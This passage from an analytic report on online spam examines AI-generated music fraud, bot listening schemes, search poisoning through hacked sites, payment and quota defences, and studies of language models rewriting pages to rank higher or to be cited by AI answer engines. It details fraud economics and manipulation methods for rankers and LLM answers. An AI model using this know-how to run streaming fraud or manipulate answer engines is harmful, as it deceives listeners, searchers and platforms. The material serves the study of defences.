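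The party didn't need fake accounts to do this. Its readers were real people who commented sincerely, so better bot detection would not have helped. Facebook's only remedy was to reward angry comments less, and by 2020 it had cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero.

### AI music and fake plays on Deezer

Music streaming fraud combines fake behaviour with machine-made content. Most services put subscription and advertising income into a pool and divide it according to each track's share of plays. The Next Web (2026) describes how people exploit this by generating thousands of songs, uploading them in bulk, and buying bots to play them.

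Streaming fraud with bots needs thousands of songs to hide the fake plays. Michael Smith of North Carolina pleaded guilty to an $8 million version of this fraud. According to his 2024 indictment, he calculated that 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 daily plays, worth about $3,300 at half a cent each. Spreading those plays over 100 songs would give each song more than 6,600 a day, which would look suspicious for unknown musicians, while spreading them over 100,000 songs would give each fewer than seven. Before generative models, a fraudster would have struggled to find that many songs.

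Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most detailed figures. When it introduced its detector in January 2025, it was receiving 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. By April 2026 the number was 75,000, or 44% of daily deliveries, according to StereoNET's *AI music now accounts for half of Deezer uploads*. In October, Wendel (2026), writing for Deezer in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported nearly 90,000 a day, with such tracks making up more than half of deliveries on peak days. These tracks receive only 1% to 3% of plays.

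Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) explains that the detector looks for artefacts that generators leave in the audio. People usually can't hear these artefacts, and recordings of real instruments rarely contain them. Each generator leaves its own kind, so the software can also identify which one produced a track. Deezer reports that the detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 uploads of each kind, that would mean about 180 missed AI tracks and fewer than nine wrongly flagged human ones. These error rates are far lower than those of most text detectors, probably because a few generators, such as Suno and Udio, produce much of the AI music, and a recording contains far more data than a page of prose.

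Deezer's researchers have been more cautious than the company has been in its press releases. In *Detecting Music Deepfakes Is Easy but Actually Hard* (2024), they reached 99.8% accuracy with an early detector but warned that a high test score was weak evidence that it worked, partly because it might fail on altered audio or on music from generators it was not trained on. Deezer says its current tool generalises better, but it has not published error rates for tracks deliberately altered to evade detection.

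The detector's output indicates a song's origin, not its quality, even though it is based on the audio. Listeners would be a poor substitute for the detector. In a survey Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs and one human song apart.

Deezer excludes every track it detects as fully AI-generated from automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, whether or not anyone has faked plays for it. It withholds royalties only for plays it judges fraudulent, whether or not the music is AI-generated, so an AI track with real listeners still earns money. In July 2026, Deezer said it would also delete AI tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

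By August 2026 Deezer had kept 42 million tracks out of recommendations. It tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, which leaves about 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day. That is more than Deezer says it receives, so the total probably includes older tracks that later scans picked up.

Deezer judged up to 85% of plays on AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. Most of the fake plays it caught were still on other music, though nobody knows how many it missed. Even if AI tracks had 3% of all plays and 85% of those were fake, they would account for only about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points.

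The small share of listening doesn't show that people dislike AI music either. Deezer attributes it to the exclusion of these tracks from recommendations. Other services have let more of them through. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track among hundreds was enough to count, and the two groups were different people. Still, many listeners have probably saved AI songs without realising it.

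### Spotify's filter, credits and badges

Spotify's position was that it shouldn't matter how someone makes music, so the spam filter it announced in September 2025 targeted uploaders' behaviour, such as uploading in bulk, posting duplicates and cutting tracks artificially short. The filter would tag offending tracks and uploaders and stop recommending them. Spotify said it would introduce the filter slowly to avoid penalising the wrong people.

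The company relied on disclosure to deal with AI. Artists could state in the credits whether they had used AI for the vocals, the instruments or the production, and the company promised not to rank a track lower because of it. That promise gives honest musicians less reason to hide their use of AI. But a fraudster with 100,000 songs has no reason to disclose it, and a credit is only the artist's statement, whereas content credentials attach a signed record to the file.

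In August 2026 Spotify stopped relying on disclosure alone to determine whether an artist exists. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, recalls the Velvet Sundown, a fake band with AI-generated photographs whose songs took off in 2025. Such profiles now get an "AI Persona" badge, and Spotify leaves them out of its recommendations by default. Artists can declare that their profile is an AI persona, but Spotify also reviews profiles and applies the badge itself, which artists can appeal. The badge covers only the name and pictures on the profile, so a real person can release fully AI-generated songs without one.

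Reviewers are starting with profiles above a certain audience size, because those account for most of what listeners see. This is a reasonable way to protect listeners, but it does much less against royalty fraud, which works by keeping the audience for every song and profile small.

By October Spotify had removed more than 50 million tracks from recommendations, in addition to deleting 75 million. It had already reported the 75 million deletions in September 2025, so that figure is little evidence of how the new filter has performed. "No single signal catches slop or spam on its own", the company said in a statement quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026). It combines listeners' behaviour, upload patterns, track information and several outside AI detectors, and it expects AI detection to get harder.

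Spotify also offered evidence that the filter works. Paul (2026) reports in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* that the company found the tracks people skipped, ignored or complained about were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam. But listeners' behaviour is one of the filter's inputs, so a track that people skip is more likely to get that label. A fairer test would be to play people a random sample of filtered and unfiltered tracks and compare how often they skip each kind.

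Deezer's rule is easier to enforce and explain, but it keeps honest musicians who work entirely with Suno out of recommendations along with the fraudsters. Spotify's approach spares those musicians but leaves more room both to miss spam and to filter out legitimate music. Deezer publishes error rates for its detector and an estimate of fraud, but Spotify has published neither for its filter, so outsiders can't tell which company recommends less spam.

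### Mass-produced video on YouTube

YouTube has relied more on payment than on labels. In July 2025 it renamed its policy on repetitious content to "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. A channel that makes near-identical videos from a template can lose its share of advertising revenue, whether or not it uses AI. The policy governs pay, so YouTube may still recommend a video that earns its uploader nothing. In January 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said the company was extending its systems against spam and clickbait to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content.

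Kapwing, a video-editing software company, made one of the few outside measurements of what reaches viewers. In late 2025 it opened a new YouTube account and looked at the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, in the feed. It classified 104 of them, or 21%, as AI-generated. Kapwing also examined the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and found 278 that posted only AI slop and had 63 billion views in total.

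The 21% comes from one account on one occasion, and Kapwing's staff decided by eye what counted as AI-generated. A new account also has no viewing history, so the feed has to rely on what holds other people's attention. A person who has used YouTube for years might see far less of this material, or far more if they watched some of it. The count of channels is better evidence that established users see it too, because billions of views are unlikely to come only from new accounts. Some of those views may come from bots, which neither count could exclude.

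If most of those views are real, watch time can't solve the problem, because people are watching. YouTube would then have to decide that some videos don't deserve promotion even though they hold attention, and to do that it needs surveys, a quality classifier or a judgement about the channel.

### Accounts that behave like people

Services have traditionally caught bots by their strange behavior, such as playing songs around the clock, skipping nothing, or all liking the same obscure track. Language-model agents can avoid such mistakes. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2024) gave 1,000 agents profiles based on real users' ratings and tested whether they could pick out films their users had watched. The agents were right roughly 60% to 70% of the time, using a model that is now several generations old. A spammer needs less accuracy, because a fake listener has to resemble some person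 but not any particular one.

Bots that collect royalties earn much less, though, if they behave like people. At half a cent a play, one of Smith's bots could earn about $95 a month. Suppose an individual subscription costs $12 a month and a family plan costs $20 for six people, or $3.33 each. A bot that plays 40 songs a day, as a person might, earns $6 a month, which loses money on the individual plan. If half of its plays go to other artists to look normal, it earns $3 and loses money even on the family plan. Free, stolen and trial accounts change this calculation, so a service has to limit those separately. For paid accounts, a cap on how much one listener can contribute may do more than another attempt to recognise bots. Withholding royalties also works without removing every bot, as did the payment blocks that banks once used against shops advertised by spam.

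Recommendations are harder to protect. A hundred careful accounts on family plans would cost about $333 a month. They only have to make a recommender predict that a certain kind of listener will enjoy an unknown song, so their own streams don't need to earn back that cost in royalties. If the song then reaches a few hundred thousand real people, the royalties from those listeners cover it. New songs, rare queries and products with six reviews are the easiest targets, for the same reason that three fake accounts could mislead Ana. Machine-made content adds more of these items every day.

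User behaviour should therefore remain a good signal for popular items, where real activity dilutes the fake, and a poor one for items that few people have tried. A ranker can improve the signal by giving more weight to accounts with a long history, a paid subscription or a verified owner, since an agent that can fake preferences within hours still can't backdate an account. This applies provenance signals to the audience as well as to the uploader, with the usual drawback that real people who have just joined, or who can't pay, count for less.

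Some agents also act for real people. If someone asks an assistant to find a quiet air purifier, and it opens twelve pages and buys a purifier, the purchase reflects real demand, but the twelve visits are weak evidence of whether a person would have found the pages useful. A shop that discards all automated activity will lose evidence of what its customers want, but if it counts that activity, it will have to distinguish customers' agents from sellers' agents, whose clicks may look exactly alike.

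## Demotion, seizures, payment blocks and quotas

A spammer who can fake both good writing and an honest audience still has to earn more than the scheme costs. Defenders can therefore go after the business by cutting off its visitors, shop, bank account or ability to publish in bulk. Most of the evidence comes from studies of hacked websites between 2010 and 2014, when researchers could track rankings and, by placing orders themselves, sales.

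### How hacked sites captured search traffic

In *Juice*, Wang and colleagues analyzed the software that the operator of the botnet they studied had installed on hacked websites. The software gave Google's crawler a page about a popular search, assembled from other search results and full of links to more hacked sites. It sent anyone who clicked through from Google to a scam, and showed everyone else, including the site's owner, the original site. This technique, called cloaking, defeats a quality classifier because the classifier scores a page that no person will see.

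In the spring of 2011, the botnet could fill the results for a trending search within 24 hours, while Google took more than 48 hours to start counteracting it. For ten days that April, it supplied 58% of the cloaked results the team found for such searches. The team began counting the botnet's active sites that autumn and never found more than 939 at once. The botnet may have been larger at its peak, since 3,822 of its hacked sites had turned up in search results in the six months before the count began.

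Cleaning up the sites one at a time achieved little. The team told nearly 70 owners that their sites were infected, but only seven removed the software. Hacked sites are also so cheap that spammers need very few visitors to each one. In *deSEO*, John, Yu and colleagues describe an attack that used more than 5,000 domains to attract about 81,000 visits, or roughly 16 per domain. A spammer who had paid $10 for each domain would have needed to earn 62 cents a visit to cover that cost.

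### Labels and demotion

*Search + Seizure*, by Wang and colleagues, studied shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. Every day from November 2013 to July 2014, the team searched Google for 16 brands and product types, using 100 search terms for each, and checked the top 100 results. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, meaning results that spammers had manipulated to bring in shoppers. These led through 27,000 "doorway" domains, most of them hacked sites, to 7,484 shops. For the five worst-affected brands, poisoned results made up between 31% and 42% of the top 100 at their peak. The team traced 58% of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns.

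Google warned searchers about some hacked sites with the label "This site may be hacked", but only 2.5% of the poisoned results carried it. One reason was that Google labelled only a site's home page, while hackers usually redirected visitors from inner pages. Labelling every page on the sites Google had already caught would have raised the number of labelled results from 68,193 to 102,104. That is still less than 4% of the total, so the larger problem was that Google had not caught most of the sites. It was also slow. For the 694 doorways that the team could time, the label took an average of 13 to 32 days to appear. (The range is wide because doorways dropped in and out of the results.)

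To find out whether demotion reduced sales, the researchers used the shops' own order numbers. If a shop numbers its orders in sequence, two test orders placed a week apart show how many orders it received in between. The team created 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and left before paying. Real customers sometimes abandon orders too, so the method gives an upper limit on sales.

A campaign's orders generally rose and fell with its visibility. KEY, the campaign with the most doorways, lost most of its places in the top 100 in mid-December 2013, and Google labelled half of the campaign's remaining results. Orders slowed soon afterwards, and KEY's shops stopped processing payments. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the campaign had stopped promoting them.

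Another campaign, MOONKIS, almost disappeared from the top ten for most of March 2014 but kept hundreds of places in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. Perhaps people who want a cheap copy of an expensive product are willing to look beyond the first page. MOONKIS may also have kept top-ten places for searches the team wasn't checking. Either way, removing the campaign from the first page for the obvious searches was not enough to hurt it.

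### Seizing domains

Brand owners can't change Google's rankings, but they can ask a court to take away a shop's domain name. Two firms that do this work obtained almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but they seized only 290 of the 7,484 shops (3.9%) observed during the eight-month study. Those 290 shops had appeared in search results for an average of 48 to 68 days before they were seized.

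The spammers kept their rankings when they lost a shop, because the doorways held the rankings and could send visitors anywhere. They redirected the doorways of 187 of the 290 seized shops to new shops, after an average of 7 days for one firm's seizures and 15 for the other's. After a brand seized a British shop selling fake Abercrombie clothes, the campaign behind it had a replacement running within 24 hours. In July 2014, when lawyers seized the first domain of a shop selling fake Chanel bags, its doorways already led to a second domain.

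Seizing a domain can also cost a brand 50 to 100 times as much as buying a new one, which takes minutes and costs a few dollars. Brands often wait months so they can include hundreds of domains in one case.

### What a visit was worth

The Chanel shop had left its visitor statistics public. It received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014, and the team estimated that it made one sale for every 151 visits, or about ten a day. These figures allow a rough estimate of what each defence would have cost a shop of that size.

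Suppose a bag sells for $250 and costs $20 to make, the study's figures for a typical fake. Suppose also that the payment processor takes 10%, or $25, and that shipping, refunds and wages take $55. The shop then keeps $150 per sale, so a visit is worth about 99 cents. The table is based on four more assumptions: a domain costs $10, the shop sells nothing until it has replaced what it lost, a new bank account takes three weeks to arrange, and the old bank keeps a tenth of the last 180 days' revenue. Banks often hold that much as security against refunds and fines.

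| What the shop loses | Cost of losing and replacing it | Profit lost meanwhile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A domain, with a spare ready the next day | $10 | $1,500 | $1,510 |
| A domain, with a replacement after seven days | $10 | $10,500 | $10,510 |
| Its bank account | $45,000 | $31,500 | $76,500 |

If the shop runs for 58 days before a seizure, it earns $87,000. A seizure that takes a week to get around costs about an eighth of that, which isn't enough reason to close. Losing the bank account costs nearly as much as the shop earned in the whole period. The sales estimate may be too high because some customers never paid, but if it were halved, all the large figures in the table would halve too, and the bank account would still be by far the most expensive loss.

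### Four years of faster clean-ups

In a longer study, *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014) tested whether steady pressure on hacked sites would eventually deter spammers. They analysed Google results for 218 drug-related searches between April 2010 and September 2013. Hacked sites that redirected visitors, mostly to unlicensed pharmacies, made up around 30% of the results in late 2010 and nearly 60% by late 2012. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% over the whole period. Even innocent searches such as "prozac side effects" returned more hacked sites than any other kind of result.

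Site owners and search engines cut the median time before a hacked site was cleaned or dropped out of the results from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 by late 2013. Meanwhile, the number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four. With about four times as many sites, each lasting about half as long, spammers got about twice as much exposure, which roughly matches the doubling in their share of results.

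The study also independently measured the effect of Google's February 2011 Panda update. The share of redirecting results fell by 2.3 percentage points the following month, then rose by 15.5 points between April and June. Google designed Panda to target content farms, so it unsurprisingly did little against hacked sites.

Redirects finally declined in 2013, after the major browsers began hiding people's search terms from the sites they visited. Simple redirecting software needed those terms to recognise a customer. Leontiadis and colleagues thought the browser change was a plausible explanation for the decline but couldn't show that it was the cause. Direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common as redirects declined.

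They thought it more promising to target "traffic brokers", separate sites to which many hacked sites sent visitors and which passed them on to one or more pharmacies. Brokers stayed up for a median of 86 days, compared with 34 for hacked sites that lasted at least two days. Only seven hosting networks supported more than ten brokers a day. But when an American network stopped hosting brokers in 2013, some moved to a Dutch one, so closing one network at a time would probably fail in the same way as seizing one domain at a time.

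### Cutting off the bank account

Banks are much harder to replace than hosting networks. A shop that takes cards needs an account with a bank in the Visa or Mastercard network. That bank has to cover refunds if the shop disappears, and the card network can fine it for serving illegal businesses. Few banks will accept such businesses as customers, and those that do charge heavily.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of the spam that sold products. Researchers had bought goods advertised in spam e-mail and traced which banks received the money. The finding matters for search spam too, because many of the same sellers paid commission to anyone who brought in customers, whether by e-mail or through search results.

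In June 2011, Visa tightened its rules and increased its fines. Around the same time, brand owners got a faster way to complain. They could buy a counterfeit of their own product and send the evidence to the card network, which would identify the seller's bank and demand that it act. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured what happened next. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 40 networks of online pharmacies and counterfeit software shops, and 429 went through. Nearly all the accounts they knew had drawn complaints disappeared within 30 days.

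Sellers also abandon accounts for other reasons, so the useful comparison is between accounts that closed after a complaint and accounts that closed without one.

| What happened to the next orders | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| The seller used the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| The seller used another bank | 69% | 45% |
| No order succeeded again | 21% | 18% |

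Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in withheld revenue. Whether complaints also put sellers out of business depended on the trade. Among software sellers, orders never succeeded again after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of 44 account closures without a complaint. Among pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints did not make them any more likely to stop selling. These numbers are small, but the researchers also found support for the difference in underground forums, where one seller of counterfeit software wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era".

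The software campaign worked better because one large manufacturer pursued every seller and then each new account they opened. Two sellers avoided the campaign by dropping that manufacturer's products, which left the manufacturer no grounds to complain, and continued to sell counterfeits of other companies' software.

The pharmacies had more money and adapted in more ways. Some telephoned new customers or demanded photo identification, to catch investigators making test purchases. These checks also put off real customers, and one marketer said only about 10% of orders were going through. Other pharmacies began selling Viagra under its chemical name to avoid trademark complaints. In 2010 close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct industry code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries or cosmetics, to disguise what was being sold.

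The pharmacies' accounts suggest how large a fall in sales they could survive. Slides by Savage (2013) divide a sales network's revenue into 70.8% direct costs, 12.8% indirect costs and 16.3% profit. If direct costs such as commission shrink in line with sales and indirect costs stay the same, sales have to fall by about 56% to eliminate the profit. Losing nine orders in ten would exceed that threshold, but having to move to a new bank once a year would not.

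The collapse of the fake antivirus trade somewhat supports the idea that payments matter more than infrastructure. Through the spring of 2011, the botnet studied in *Juice* sent most of its visitors to fake antivirus programs, which invent an infection and charge for removing it. In June the FBI acted against the industry, and a news report that Wang and colleagues cite linked its decline to a shake-up in card processing. From July to October, hardly any of the botnet's search results redirected visitors. Its operator tried counterfeit software, malicious downloads and pay-per-click advertising, but activity never returned to its earlier level. The operator still controlled 821 hacked sites that December but apparently had no equally profitable use for them. However, this evidence rests mainly on timing, and activity had already fallen well below its April peak.

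Payment blocks need a payment company that is willing to act, and the lack of good alternatives to cards helped them in 2012. Sellers who had lost their accounts tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success, but far more people have used cryptocurrency since then. Payment blocks also can't stop spam that doesn't sell anything illegal. Card networks have no reason to intervene when a company pays to have its legal product recommended in AI answers. A content farm gets its money from an advertising network, so that network would have to withhold the money, as Deezer does with royalties from fake plays.

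### Limiting how much one account can publish

A quota doesn't require anyone to decide whether an item is spam. It limits how many items one account can publish, so a spammer who wants to publish more has to get more accounts. The cost of each item is then

**cost of text + (price of an account / number of items it publishes before it closes)**

In an invented example, an account costs $10 and a thousand-word article costs three cents to produce. If the account can publish 1,000 articles before the platform closes it, the total cost is four cents per article. If the platform allows two articles a month and closes the account after three months, the account publishes six articles at about $1.70 each, nearly all of which is the cost of the account. Without the quota, making accounts 35% more expensive would add less than half a cent per article.

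In September 2023, after machine-written books began to appear in its shop, Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. The limit affects almost no honest authors, because no human writes books that quickly, but it still lets one account publish more than 1,000 books a year.

arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before peer review, chose a much tighter limit. From 1 October 2026 it has allowed each submitter two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who went far beyond it. AI tools removed that limit. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these months also brought almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv allows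 authors to use AI and presents the cap as a stopgap, so it is a way of rationing moderators' time more than a judgement that the extra papers are spam.

Groups can get around the rule by taking turns submitting, because it applies only to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. telescoper (2026), who writes a blog about astronomy, expects large collaborations to do this, and a group producing papers in bulk could do the same. With a limit of two papers a month per submitter, a team of 20 can still submit 40.

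Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours volunteers have for moderation. AI tools and automated laboratories let some researchers get from a question to a result in days, and arXiv will now turn away good papers along with bad ones. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. This is a fair criticism of any quota low enough to have much effect. Amazon avoided the problem by setting its limit far above what a person could write, but that made the limit much less effective.

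Web search engines can't control how much people publish, but they can limit how many pages they show from each site. Google generally lists no more than two among its top results. A spammer can get around this by using more domains, but domains still cost money, even though generating pages now costs almost nothing.

### The costs that cheap text leaves in place

Machine-written text helps some spammers far more than others. The table shows how many visits would pay for each item, using the earlier prices for 1,000 articles ($10,000 from human writers and $30 from a model). The article site earns one cent a visit from advertising, and the shop is the one selling fake Chanel bags.

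| What the spammer pays for | Article site | Counterfeit shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written articles | 1,000,000 visits | 10,100 visits |
| 1,000 machine-written articles | 3,000 visits | 30 visits |
| One new domain at $10 | 1,000 visits | 10 visits |
| Losing a bank account | Not applicable | 77,000 visits |

The shop could have recovered the cost of human writers in a week, but it didn't need them. It relied on cloaked pages that only a crawler would read, and spammers had automated the writing of those by 2010. Language models therefore change little for the most profitable kinds of spam. The growth should come mainly from spam that earns very little per visit, which is also the easiest to make unprofitable again, since even a small extra cost per page could exceed what the page earns.

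Spammers still have to pay for a domain or account that a ranker already trusts, for a place to publish, and for a way to collect the money. Hacking is the main way to avoid paying for a trusted domain, and it could become cheaper if AI makes vulnerable sites easier to break into. Few spammers have to hack sites themselves. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues) describes an underground economy in which specialists sell each part of an online crime separately.

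Because these parts have prices, defenders can measure their own effect by how much the prices change. Google (2015) studied what people needed to register its accounts in bulk, and used the findings to raise the accounts' black-market price by 30% to 40%. An increase of that size wouldn't stop a counterfeit shop earning $1,500 a day, but it could stop someone who earns a cent a visit and needs a new account for every few articles.

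## Language models that rewrite pages to rank higher

Quotas and account prices limit how many pages a spammer can publish, but they don't stop anyone from editing a page that is already online. With a language model, a publisher can rewrite a page for a few cents, see where it ranks, and rewrite it again. Researchers call this contest for higher rankings "competitive search". They mostly study edits that leave a page useful, but a spammer can use the same method.

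### Ranking as a repeated game

In the researchers' model, several publishers compete for one query. In each round, they edit their pages and the ranker ranks the pages. Every publisher then sees the ranking and the text of the other pages, but not the ranker's formula or scores.

Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, ordering pages by how likely each one is to be relevant. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) proved that this principle, which makes sense for a fixed set of pages, can be suboptimal when authors change their pages in response to the ranking.

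Suppose 100 people search for "jaguar"; 60 want the car and 40 want the animal. Two authors have written equally good pages about the car, and a third has written about the animal. All three want first place, because most clicks go there. A ranker that follows the principle always puts a car page first, so the third author never wins and switches to cars, which gives each author a one-in-three chance of first place. The 40 people who want the animal then find nothing useful, however far down they look.

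Suppose instead that the ranker puts a car page first 60% of the time and an animal page first 40% of the time. With the original three pages, the first result is right for 52 searchers in 100 (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), compared with 60 under the principle. But the third author's page now ranks first 40% of the time, and would do so only a third of the time if the author switched to cars. The author therefore keeps the animal page, and every searcher can find a relevant page by scrolling. Once authors have responded to the ranking, searchers are served better than they would be under the principle.

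It is less clear whether the editing ever stops. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) proves that under the probability ranking principle, publishers who keep making improvements eventually reach a point where none can gain by editing further. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) finds that publishers often fail to reach such a point if they also want to stay close to their original documents, and that the instability harms searchers in the long run. Both results can be right because the models differ. Whether a ranker produces stability depends partly on what publishers want besides rank, which a search engine can't observe.

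### Students copy the winner

For *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues ran the earliest controlled contests. Five or six students competed to rank highest for each of 31 queries, starting from an example of a relevant page. *LEMSS* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students' main strategy was to copy material from pages that had recently won. Winners tended to leave their own pages unchanged.

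Copying the winning page is a reasonable response to a secret ranking formula. Suppose that pages score highest with some ideal amount of a feature, such as how often the query's words appear, and score lower with more or less. The winning page is the best clue an author has to that amount. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes copying past winners as a "minimax regret equilibrium", which means that when everyone copies, no author can reduce their greatest possible regret by doing something else. Regret here is the gap between the result an author gets and the best one they could have had.

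Copying also makes pages more alike. In later student contests that Mordo and colleagues cite, authors wrote increasingly similar pages, which can reduce the amount of relevant material available. In *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (2024), Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues had each author compete to rank for several queries at once. Authors still copied, though somewhat less when they could use generative AI.

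### Language models as authors

In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), Bardas, Mordo and colleagues entered GPT-4o in the students' contests. Their prompt included some past rankings and asked the model to edit a page so that it would rank first, while keeping it very similar to the original and no longer than 150 words. They tried 192 versions. Of the best two, one showed the model pairs of pages and which page in each pair had ranked higher, and the other showed it the full ranked lists from the last two rounds.

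The team first replayed old contests. The model edited one page at a time, while the students' pages changed as they originally had. The team scored each page by dividing the number of places it gained by the most it could have gained, so a page that rose from fourth to second would score 2/3. In the contests that Raifer and colleagues ran, pages edited with the two prompts averaged 0.35 and 0.32, while the students' pages averaged about −0.09.

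The replay overstates the model's advantage. The model never had to defend first place, the students couldn't respond to its edits, and every place it gained, another page lost. The team then ran a live contest on 15 queries without telling the students that one of their rivals was a program. The model's lead in that contest was much smaller, at 0.098 to 0.029 with the first prompt and 0.050 to −0.013 with the second.

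In the live contest, human judges found 80% of the model's pages relevant, compared with about 65% of the students'. The results for quality depended on the prompt. When the prompt used ranked lists, the model wrote acceptable pages more often than the students in the same games (91% to 73%), but when it used pairs, the model did so less often (82% to 93%). With so few queries, some of that difference may be due to chance.

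LEMSS simulates ranking contests without students. Mordo and colleagues used it to run 30-round contests between copies of one small open model, usually Llama 3.1, and gave each copy a different character, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. They compared two of these contests with a seven-round contest between students. All three had four players per query.

Among the students, the best player for each query won about 4.6 of the seven rounds on average. The best copy of Llama won about 10.5 of 30. If the winner of each round were picked at random, the best of four players would still win about 3 of seven rounds and 10 of 30. Some students were therefore much better than their rivals, while no copy of Llama seems to have had a lasting advantage.

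Human judges rated the quality of Llama's winning pages at 2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, and the students' at 2.05 to 2.15. Llama's pages were slightly less relevant. They were also more alike, although few were outright copies. After seven rounds, the student contest still averaged 3.8 different pages out of four, and the Llama contests averaged 3.6 and 3.75. Gemma 2, another small model, copied far more, and only about half the pages in its five-player contest were still different by the end. Telling Llama not to copy kept more of its pages distinct but seemed to make them worse, perhaps because the winning pages were worth learning from.

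Part of this sameness comes from the design, since the players in each contest were copies of one model. Publishers on the web use a wider range of models, so their pages might converge less.

Training a model to compete works better than prompting it. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small models on pairs of pages, one ranked first and one ranked last, to write more like the first. They then entered a trained model in contests against four untrained ones, where it would win 20% of rounds by chance. A version of Mistral trained on isolated edits won 29% of rounds, while one trained on simulated contests, in which rivals were also editing, won 60%.

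The researchers concluded that a publisher has to learn how rivals behave as well as what the ranker rewards. That is plausible, but according to their published procedure, the simulated contests also produced 30 training pairs per query instead of one, and the extra data could explain part of the gap. The trained model's advantage was largest at the start and had shrunk by round 30, as the untrained models improved.

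### Rewriting pages for AI answers

AI answer engines give site owners another stage to influence, because a language model chooses which retrieved pages to cite. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimisation (GEO) in a paper first posted in November 2023. They collected about 1,000 questions, with five websites for each, and had a model rewrite one site's text. Some rewrites added statistics, quotations or citations, and others made the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative. They measured how many words of the answer were about that site and reported that such edits could raise its visibility substantially.

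In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses in this experiment. Only one site at a time used the method, but many would adopt it if it worked. A word count also doesn't show which page the model prefers, so they measured how much earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite. Citation order matters a good deal in a list of recommended products, but it may matter less in a factual answer, where a publisher might prefer supplying a whole paragraph near the end to being cited first.

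The methods were tested on more than 1,900 queries in six domains. The table shows the average number of places a page gained when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. The "summary" method puts a short outline at the top of the page to guide the model.

| Domain | Adding statistics | Adding a summary | Moving the page to the top of the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail products | −0.07 | +0.36 | +2.77 |
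| Video games | 0.00 | +0.24 | +1.89 |
| Books | −0.11 | +0.14 | +1.60 |
| Web questions | −0.53 | +0.10 | +0.87 |
| News | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.70 |
| Debates | −0.80 | +0.15 | +1.54 |

Of 54 combinations of method and domain, only three produced a statistically significant gain: the summary for retail products and video games, and a general polish of the text for retail products. None did when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers. Even the summary for retail products left 61% of pages where they were and moved 13% down. The last column shows the most that ordinary SEO could achieve, because the experimenters assigned first place, which a real publisher has to earn. Still, the gap between that column and the rewrites is so large that even a modest rise in the search results would probably help a page more than any of the rewrites.

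Puerto and colleagues then let more of the ten pages for each query adopt the same method. The average gain per adopter fell steadily and approached zero when all ten had adopted it. This is nearly inevitable, because one page can move up only if another moves down. A publisher that drops a working method falls behind those that keep it, so they may all end up paying for rewrites that don't improve their rankings.

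C-SEO Bench gives the model a fixed set of pages, but on the web a search system has to find a page again after each rewrite. For *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a full search system with 171,003 web pages, a retriever that matches words, a second model that reorders the results, and GPT-5-mini to write the answers. For each query, they picked a page from the top ten, had a model rewrite it without seeing the query, and ran the search again.

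| What the model rewrote | Retrieved in the first 20 | Still in the top ten after reordering | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Title, description, headings and data markup | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |

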